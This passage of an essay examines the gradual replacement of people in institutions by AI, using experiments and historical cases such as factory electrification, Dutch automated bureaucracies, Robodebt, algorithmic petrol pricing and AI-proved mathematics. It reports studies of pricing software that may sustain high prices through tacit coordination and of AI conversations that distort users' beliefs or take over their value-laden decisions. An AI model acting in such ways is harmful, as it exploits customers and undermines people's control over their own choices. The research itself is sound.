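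These experiments show how a role's output might depend on its inputs, but they leave out most other parts of an organization. The judges worked for an hour or less, without clerks or colleagues, and nobody's liberty or money depended on the result. Also, 200 runs of GPT-5 are not equivalent to 200 judges. Because GPT-5 gave the same answer to the same case every time, lawyers could run it on a case before filing suit, and more disputes might settle. Higher courts might also hear fewer disagreements between lower courts. No lawyers or higher courts took part in either experiment, so the results don't show whether these changes would happen.

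### Digital twins

A digital twin is meant to imitate a particular person, unlike an AI that replaces a judge, which doesn't have to imitate any particular judge. Researchers usually make a twin by giving a language model a long record of someone's answers and asking it to respond as that person would. This is the nearest thing in the experimental literature to the chip in Chalmers's argument, though it copies only the person's answers, not how their brain produces them.

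In the largest test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

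They measured accuracy as

1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (length of the answer scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the gap is one point out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 83%. The researchers also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question. The correlation is high when people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

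| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no AI) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% a model scores with no information about the person, and random answers score 63%. The extra information improved the correlation more, though 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues give an example of how accuracy and correlation can differ. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

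Earlier studies had been more encouraging. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys predicted people's answers to a national survey 86% as well as the people's own earlier answers did. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure accuracy. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across many questions for one person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting what most people think. Calculating the correlation across many people for one question tests whether the model can predict how people differ from one another.

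*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, supports the more cautious reading. It reports that many models stayed close to generic expectations about how people score, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### Why averages aren't enough

A made-up example shows why this matters for organizations. Half the adults in a town would answer 2 and half would answer 6 when asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing they are to join the volunteer fire brigade. Twins that always answer 4 would reproduce the town's average exactly. But if everyone who answers 5 or more joins, half the real adults will join and none of the twins will, so a town of twins would have no fire brigade.

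The AI twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers were also often off, typically by about a third of the standard deviation of people's answers. Using the twins to estimate what a population thinks on average was slightly less accurate than asking ten randomly chosen people.

An employer might welcome some of the differences. The twins knew more facts than the people they imitated and made fewer errors in quantitative reasoning. They were also more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. However, if the answers of a hundred employees' twins all lean towards those of the same underlying model, the twins will also tend to make the same errors.

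Peng and colleagues also tried newer models than GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and several other arrangements, but the best correlation they found was 0.232. Better source material may matter more than a better model. We can learn little from five hundred survey answers about how an accountant handles a difficult client, but we might learn a lot from years of her emails. Surveys also don't test how a twin would learn, keep a promise or respond to a colleague it had worked with for ten years.

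### Groups made only of AI

Chalmers could assume that the brain would work as before if each neuron had an exact replacement. If the replacements are only roughly right, researchers have to test the group as well as its members.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, put LLM agents in the role of human players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Hundreds of people had earlier played it repeatedly with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 units each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

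Nine language models played in the same kind of network, and their levels of cooperation varied widely. The closest match to people, a version of Llama 4, followed the human pattern, with cooperation falling in the early rounds and then levelling off. On a network of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time and the model 29%. Individual people differed much more from one another than the AI players did, with a standard deviation in cooperation rates of 0.17 compared with 0.07. The AI players also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

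The resemblance is less impressive because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its fit to the human data on this network. Its players also followed different rules from the human players, so there is little reason to expect them to keep resembling people if the payoffs changed. Two populations could therefore have similar cooperation curves but be organized differently.

AI populations can also develop their own conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used a naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name. Populations of language models settled on shared names without a leader. When the choice was between Q and M, M won all 40 runs, and Alice beat Bob in all 40 too. F beat J in only 24 of 40, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Agents committed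 to Q could overturn M, but only if there were enough of them.

Whether a population in the naming game settles on M or Q doesn't matter, but it could matter if AI systems in hospitals or tax offices converged just as reliably on a way of filling in forms that nobody had chosen. The game shows only that such convergence is possible, since its players have no bosses, customers or laws that could show them a convention is bad.

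Researchers disagree about how alike language models are in more open-ended work. Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models give strikingly uniform answers to creative requests. In one of their main examples, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found no such collapse into two clusters. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some extra similarity remained, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real, but they found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

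The useful comparison for a handover is between the AI and the people it would replace. If two language models gave similar answers to a question on which human experts would also agree, nothing would be lost by replacing the experts.

Other researchers simulate whole institutions. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an artificial market in which AI agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of customers and businesses. It lets researchers measure how well the market serves its customers and how easy the agents are to manipulate. But the customers and businesses are synthetic, so it can't show whether an agent would buy what a particular person would have bought.

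*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares ways of organizing AI agents in a simulation. Agents arranged in a hierarchy were about 12 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task than a single expert agent. Committees and assembly lines also did worse than the single expert, while agents that shared a memory or could change their own structure did better. The paper's explanation is that human hierarchies depend on employment relations, accountability and shared expectations, which the agents lack. If that is right, a firm that replaced its employees with AIs but kept its organization chart might soon need to reorganize. However, the result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about the cost of passing information between agents, and the study did not involve any real firms.

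### Replacing one stage of the work

Experiments that mix people and AI come closer to the middle of Chalmers's series. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the structure of a task fixed and changed who did each part. Every story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with each contributor receiving the previous contributor's output. The experiment produced 427 stories with 333 human participants.

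When AI did every stage, raters found the stories more creative than those from all-human chains, but also more alike. Li and colleagues then put a person in one role and left the rest to AI. A human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI stages. A human reviser also increased variety but lowered the creativity ratings. A human writer or reviewer made much less difference to variety.

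These mixed chains all gave one kind of role to people and the others to AI, yet their results differed. This may be because people more often cut or transformed what they received, while AI tended to keep it and elaborate on it. A plan shapes everything that follows, so a person with an odd idea has the most influence at the start. Counting the people who remain is therefore not enough to tell how far a handover has gone.

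The task was short and each story stood alone. At a publishing house, by contrast, the planner would see which books sold and change her next plan. An AI writer there might also learn to ignore a planner whose ideas it found unpromising.

### Commuters and a warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested groups with different proportions of AI. Every player chooses between two identical roads each day. If n of the N players choose a road, the trip on it takes

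20 + 80n/N minutes.

Everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the players split evenly, and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road.

Each day the players received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, along with a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so that road might become congested. Groups of 20 people coped well, with some usually following the tip and others usually doing the opposite. Overall, they followed it 51% of the time. Agents running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini followed it only 3% of the time. They expected the others to switch, so almost all of them stayed on the crowded road each day.

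In one group, 50 agents split 47 to 3 between two roads. A trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any one agent there could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching. Even after 100 rounds of experience, the agents didn't change their behaviour.

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 groups of 20 players, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were AI agents. They ran the all-human and all-AI groups separately. The table gives average trip times in minutes.

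| AI agents among 20 players | Whole group | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 |

In groups with ten agents, the average would not have revealed a problem, because the people had adapted. They took the tip 65% of the time with five agents, 83% with ten and 91% with fifteen, because the road that the agents avoided was reliably quicker. They did this without knowing how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63% of the group when the true share was a quarter, and 69% when it was three quarters.

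The remaining people therefore masked the effects of the replacements by changing their own behaviour, until too few of them were left. Testing agents individually might not have revealed the problem either, because some people behaved the same way. Of the 120 people who received the warning in all-human groups, 11 took the tip less than 10% of the time, so a single agent that did this would have looked like a stubborn commuter. In comparable all-AI groups, 98 of 100 agents did it.

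It is less clear who was harmed. The people in the groups with fifteen agents had much shorter trips than people in all-human groups. The agents' trips were longer, so if each agent were driving a customer to work, most of the harm would fall on the customers who had let an agent choose their road.

The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, all-AI groups that had been warned about the tip averaged about 92 minutes, but 70 to 75 when the model reasoned before answering. With small models from Anthropic and Google, trips also took longer after the warning, but only by three to five minutes on average. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did badly at its default setting even without the warning. Real drivers also have traffic apps, appointments and more than two roads, so the experiment is better evidence that such a failure can occur than that it would occur on a real motorway.

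### Agreeing on a description

In a language game, the effect of adding AI even changed direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, asked groups of 24 to describe an ambiguous figure made of geometric pieces. Players met in random pairs for 40 rounds and saw each other's descriptions after each round. The researchers then measured how similar the group's final descriptions were, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1.

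The all-human group scored 0.695. The score was 8% higher when three of the 24 players were AI agents, but it fell to 0.534 when a third were agents. It was still below the all-human level when half were agents, and rose to 0.725 when three quarters were.

The first increase in the number of AI agents seemed to help groups agree, but agreement looked about the same with eighteen agents, the most tested, as with three, the fewest. What the groups agreed on had changed. Players in groups with three agents described something like a sitting rabbit, while those in groups with eighteen listed triangles and squares. The people in the groups with eighteen agents also reported less agreement with their group's description.

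The geometric description might be more useful to an engineer, although Chen and colleagues argue that people find a rabbit easier to remember and pass on. It is clearer that the convention increasingly came from the agents, which started out with similar wording and changed it less than people did. When a third of the players were agents from a smaller, weaker model, the score was 0.725, apparently because those agents' descriptions weren't consistent enough for the people to adopt them.

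These numbers call for caution because there seems to have been only one group at each proportion, so ordinary differences between groups could explain some of the rise and fall. The main agents also ran on a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which newer models outperform. And a group of strangers describing a picture has no dictionary, boss or shared history to keep its language stable.

### How people respond to the replacements

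A like-for-like replacement also has to leave the other people's behaviour unchanged, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a simple program repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Telling the people that the fourth player was an AI rather than a human made no detectable difference to how much they cooperated. But they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much the fourth player had contributed. In the description game, people saw their partner's words and were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group where most players were agents.

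AI can also affect how people treat each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which automated steering made people less likely to take turns giving way. They remained less accommodating after the assistance ended. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities. Members preferred having an AI facilitator, though it made no significant difference to how much they agreed. It also slightly reduced how much they talked, and it shifted support towards or away from particular charities. A researcher who measured only agreement and satisfaction would have missed the effect on the charities.

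### One member at a time

None of these experiments quite reproduces the neuron-replacement series. Ezaki and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared different groups with different proportions of AI, whereas Chalmers's argument follows a single brain through every stage. A limited search of the literature found no experiment that replaces the members of one working human group with AI one by one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review from July 2026, still treats the effect of changing the proportion of AI in a group as something to test, and predicts that performance will first rise and then fall as the proportion grows.

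The difference matters because a group's history can affect how it responds to replacements. A team that had worked together for months before the first replacement might have habits strong enough to make the newcomers conform. Or it might adjust to each small change until it had accepted a result it would have refused in a single step. Comparing separate groups can't distinguish these possibilities.

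A good experiment would need control groups in which human newcomers replaced members at the same rate, since any newcomer disrupts a team. It would have to replace members in random order, because the writing experiment suggests that some roles matter much more than others. Only some groups should know which members are AI. It would also need to test how each group responds to an unexpected problem at each stage.

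Even then, the volunteers would not depend on their places in the group for a living. A player replaced by an AI in the two-road game still gets her fee. She pays no tax to the experimenters and can't strike against them, so the game would leave out the kind of dependence that Kulveit and his co-authors worry about losing.

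## What happened when machines took over roles in practice

People who lose their jobs to machines have more at stake than volunteers in a two-road game, so real-world replacements can reveal effects that experiments miss. These cases are also harder to interpret, because nobody sets up a control group and several things usually change at once. For each case, it helps to ask what the machine replaced, what stayed the same, and what people changed afterwards.

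### Motors on the old shafts

The economist Paul David made factory electrification a standard example in 1990 by comparing the slow gains from computers with those from electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened on the factory floor.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

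American manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they usually put the motor where the engine had been and changed little else. In 1895 a professor visiting the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found two motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, still through shafts and belts. This was close to a like-for-like replacement, and a weaver would have had little reason to work differently.

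During the 1890s some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 such motors, so one department could stop, or work overtime, without turning the shafts in the others. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to power by belt from a single engine. Eventually manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and install overhead cranes where the shafts had been in the way.

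Energy savings were a minor benefit of electric drive, because power was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. In a summary of manufacturers' reports from 1901, the reported increase in output was 20% to 30% or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Engineers who favored electricity collected these reports, so the figures may be too high. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

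Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright think the delay was largely because old factories still worked well enough that replacing them would not have paid.

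They attribute only part of the surge to rebuilt factories. Electricity from large power stations had become much cheaper. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers therefore had more reason to use labour carefully and became choosier about whom they hired.

The history of factory electrification fits the economists' distinction between swapping one component and redesigning the system around it. It is a limited guide to a handover, though, because a steam engine makes no decisions, so nobody lost authority when a motor replaced it. The timing may be more instructive, since someone who studied American factories in 1895, before the redesign, could reasonably have concluded that electricity did not change how they were organized.

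### From caseworkers to system designers

In some government offices, machines replaced people who did make decisions. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) follow two Dutch examples in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

For decades, officials at the State Student Grants Department had a great deal of freedom to decide who got a grant and how much. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might decide that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

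Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and at first they mainly stored records and printed the officials' decisions. Printing decisions from templates required sorting the possible decisions into categories, and a computer could apply those categories only if every application contained the same kinds of information. Automating one step therefore led the department to standardize the steps before it. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed.

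A law passed in 1986 specified the assessment in detail, and most staff now entered data from forms. A person examined an application only if the student filed an objection. After about 1996, the agency reorganized again. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency linked its systems to tax and municipal records.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the final say. The government then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central computer system. Cameras photographed number plates, and the system sent out fixed fines. The new law removed the chance of a lower fine for a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing.

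The agencies still paid grants and collected fines, but the rules, the jobs and the connections between offices all changed. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems, because they have to decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it, and they decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected it. An official who misread those rules would have affected only her own cases, but the designers' reading affected every student it applied to.

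The new arrangement had advantages. Coming by car no longer affected a decision, and girls were not paid less for being able to sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the halfway stage, with officials working at screens, may have been worse than either the old offices or full automation. Keeping people involved may therefore not be enough to make a handover safe.

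Politicians approved the individual changes to the law and the spending on computers, but there was never an open debate about whether the whole transformation was a good idea. This suggests that people can miss a reorganization even when they vote for each part of it.

Both agencies applied detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, which made them unusually easy to automate. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether the same thing would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) maintain that the description is accurate for large agencies like these, and add that such agencies now use data science to decide where to direct resources.

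A more recent case from Australia shows what can happen when officials stop checking. The country's welfare agency had long compared the income that people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records, and staff looked into cases where the figures didn't match. The scheme known as Robodebt, which ended in 2019, largely automated this process. A computer spread each person's annual income evenly across the year, and people whose reports didn't match these averages had to prove that they owed nothing.

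Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her annual income was $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The computer would count $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing. A caseworker with her payslips would have seen at once that she earned all the money while she was employed. The Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found it neither fair nor legal. The law on who was entitled to benefits hadn't changed, but the agency had removed a step where someone might notice that the calculation made no sense.

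### Petrol stations that watch each other

Researchers have measured what happens in petrol retailing when software replaces one decision-maker and when it replaces all of them. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The software took over some or all of the work of setting prices, while the stations, their rivals and the fuel stayed the same.

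Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised stations' profit margins, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. A shorter article with the same title by two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), reports that margins rose by about 15% at the average adopting station and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), a study of airline pricing, cites the published paper by Assad and colleagues for a figure of 38%. Their earlier working paper put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

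German gas stations don't announce that they use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden shifts in four aspects of each station's pricing, such as how often its price changed and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these aspects shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in summer 2017. Because adopters might have already differed from other stations, the researchers used the adoption rate across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

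In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. Faster matching can keep prices high, even though it sounds good for drivers.

Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts half of the other's customers, it sells 1,500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €120. Once the rival matches the cut, the customers go back, and both stations earn €80 an hour for the rest of a 12-hour day. The cut gains €20 an hour until the rival responds and loses €20 an hour afterwards, so it is profitable only if the rival takes more than six hours to respond. If both stations know that the other will respond within minutes, neither has a reason to cut its price.

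A station owner who tried the software while her competitor still set prices by hand might have seen nothing unusual in the local margin. The effect came from the interaction between stations, as it did for the AI commuters who all stayed on the crowded road. An organization can also change without anyone adding a role or moving a job. Here, each station still set a price and watched its neighbour, but responded differently.

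The evidence doesn't prove that the programs learned to collude. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. They also couldn't see whether rival stations had bought the same software. If so, a single supplier might have been coordinating prices for several customers, which would need a different remedy.

Later evidence from Sweden is mixed. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which stations used which software between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak. Simpler programs that follow fixed rules were very common. In places with two competing stations, algorithms again responded faster to price cuts than people did. Because so few stations used AI, the Swedish data provide little evidence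 about what happens when every competitor adopts it, so they don't contradict the German finding. They are evidence against expecting higher margins wherever AI sets the price.

Margins can also change because of how competitors are connected, whether people or machines set the prices. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes seven years of data from Melbourne, where six large retailers shared information through a private platform. The researchers concluded that the retailers used the platform to coordinate prices, raising margins by about 30%.

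On 1 April 2026, Germany changed its rules on when filling stations can change their prices. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), which covers about 15,000 stations, found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The effect was strongest at first, then weakened. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), a summary of the same study, adds that small chains and independent stations raised their margins more than large chains. Anyone who measured the effect of pricing software that spring without allowing for the new rule could easily have attributed the rule's effect to the software.

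### Theorems without mathematicians

By 2026, AI was solving some of the most important open problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The computer confirmed that the proof is correct, but mathematicians hadn't yet worked out why it succeeds.

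AI has begun to prove theorems extremely well, but when people did this work, it had other benefits too. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually understood something new and could explain it to others. Students became researchers by working on problems, and universities decided whom to hire partly by what candidates had proved. Nobody needed to plan for these benefits separately while people did the proving.

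In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that these benefits were at risk. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of success, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings.

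*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, gives a fuller account of the declaration. The medallists describe how researchers explain a new idea in talks, simplify it and eventually teach it to students, sometimes over decades. They say that companies have rushed out solutions without properly citing earlier work or identifying what is new in them. They also worry that students will miss the practice that turns them into mathematicians.

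Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully understand. He expects groups of mathematicians to study AI proofs in a similar way.

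That seems plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which thousands of people want to understand. But most theorems have a much smaller audience, and AI can produce them faster than people can study them. The people who wrote the classification also understood their own parts of it, while mathematicians may have to start from nothing with an AI-written proof.

Some effects on careers are already visible. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 universities. DeepTech reports that they received 268 replies. Nearly 70% of respondents had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters had lost some of their motivation. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. Radar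 Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected academic jobs to become harder to get.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so its respondents aren't a random sample, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured what people expected to do, and some who plan to leave will stay. On the other hand, the respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

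The job market for mathematicians may need to change even if every new theorem is correct, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 people apply for a post, and 20 of them are excellent mathematicians. Without AI, 16 of those 20 have written a strong paper, and so have 8 of the other 80, so two thirds of the applicants with a strong paper are excellent. If AI helps nine out of ten people in each group produce a strong paper, 18 excellent applicants and 72 others will have one. Only a fifth of the applicants with a strong paper are then excellent, the same share as among all 100 applicants. The hiring committee has the same members and rules, but a strong paper no longer helps it identify excellent mathematicians.

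For this reason, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities rely less on papers and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. They don't think AI makes mathematicians obsolete, and they expect people to spend more time interpreting and explaining what AI discovers. They write that mathematics could no longer continue in the old way "even if AI progress stopped today".

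The profession might well be better for it. Etingof and Gerovitch criticize what they call an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to publish first. But their proposals would have to replace several things the old system provided as a by-product. Nobody can know yet whether students trained mainly by explaining AI's results will understand mathematics as deeply as students who struggled to prove things themselves.

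### A replacement that someone could test

Software engineers can sometimes check directly whether a replacement matches the original. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. One engineer supervising Claude rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days. Because the old program still existed, tests could check the new one against it.

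Such a test gives both programs the same input and compares what they do. If they always do the same thing, users can switch without noticing, even though the code is completely different. Chalmers's standard is stricter because he also requires the internal organization to match, but matching behavior is enough for most users.

How reassuring it is to pass the tests depends on how thorough they are. If the new version differs from the old one on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so 3,000 tests that show no difference are good evidence that the two versions differ on at most about one input in a thousand. The calculation assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones tested, so it provides very little evidence about rare or unfamiliar situations.

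A government office could try something similar by running new software on 3,000 old grant applications. But the original officials often disagreed, so the office would have to decide whose answers were right.

Replacing the current grant software with a new program would be easier, since the two programs should agree on every case. So like-for-like replacement is easiest after an institution has turned its work into explicit rules. The Dutch agency went through its biggest changes while it was turning its work into rules.

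Mathematicians have an even better test for one part of their work, because Lean can verify that a proof is correct. But nobody has a comparable test for whether people have learned anything from a proof, or whether a student is learning to do research. Having an exact test may even make matters worse if companies concentrate on what it measures.

There is no correct petrol price to test a pricing program against. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could run pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and look for any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. This would test how a replacement interacts with its neighbours. The authority would still have to guess which programs competitors were using, and the programs might keep learning after the test.

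Replacements in courts, parliaments and newspapers are even harder to test, because people disagree about what these institutions should do and nobody can rerun an election with different staff. The closest thing to a test is a long period in which the old and new arrangements operate side by side and people can go back to the old one.

### What a million and a half conversations can show

AI has also begun to take over informal roles, such as that of the friend who helps someone decide whether to end a relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how this affects people's control over their own lives, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

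The researchers used AI to classify the conversations so that none of them had to read anyone's private messages. They looked for conversations that might give someone false beliefs, lead them to adopt the AI's moral judgments instead of their own, or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their values. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

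Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of all conversations. At that rate, 100 million similar conversations a day would include 76,000 of these cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

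These figures mostly describe what could happen. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had actually acted on a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, people had done something with the AI's help that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted sending it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people would never come back to tell the AI what had happened.

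Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so an AI company that relied on satisfaction scores to decide whether its product was a good replacement for a friend would be misled.

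Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measure from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors predict, although two people worked on both papers. They count someone as empowered if she understands her situation, judges it by her own values and acts on them, even if she has little influence over the world around her. A former tax official could fully meet that standard while software made every decision she used to make. A disempowerment rate of zero would therefore be compatible with a complete handover, and a high rate, though worrying for other reasons, wouldn't show that people had lost control of institutions.

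The study may still be relevant to the early stages of a handover, because Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI assistants to compete with people working alone before AI competes by itself. Researchers who looked at work conversations as well as personal ones might see officials starting to accept whatever an assistant recommends.

### Replacements that nobody writes about

These cases all became known because something interesting happened. If a firm replaces a clerk with software and nothing else changes, historians and economists have little to write about. If 10 out of 100 replacements led to a reorganization, and researchers described all 10 but only one of the other 90, about 91% of the published cases would involve reorganization, although the true rate would be 10%. We therefore can't use the cases in this section to estimate how often AI changes the organizations that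 adopt it.

Studies can also be biased in the other direction, because reorganization may take decades and a study of the first few years would miss it. The Ponemah mill in 1895 and the Dutch grants office in the late 1960s would both have looked like cases of successful like-for-like replacement.

Some replacements remained stable for a long time. Electric motors turning the old kind of shaft had become uncommon by the end of the First World War, but Devine found that some older plants kept the arrangement until the 1960s. He learned only from a former employee that a shoe factory in Maine had used it until 1962.

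The people who ran that factory could apparently keep their old layout for decades after their competitors had better ones. A business with modest ambitions and paid-off machinery may not need to be the most efficient. An office that works mainly with documents has no shafts to tear out, so its owners might reorganize it sooner, but its laws, contracts and habits can be just as hard to change. Nobody has yet counted how many offices have given AI an existing role without changing anything around it.

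## What remains of the analogy when organization changes

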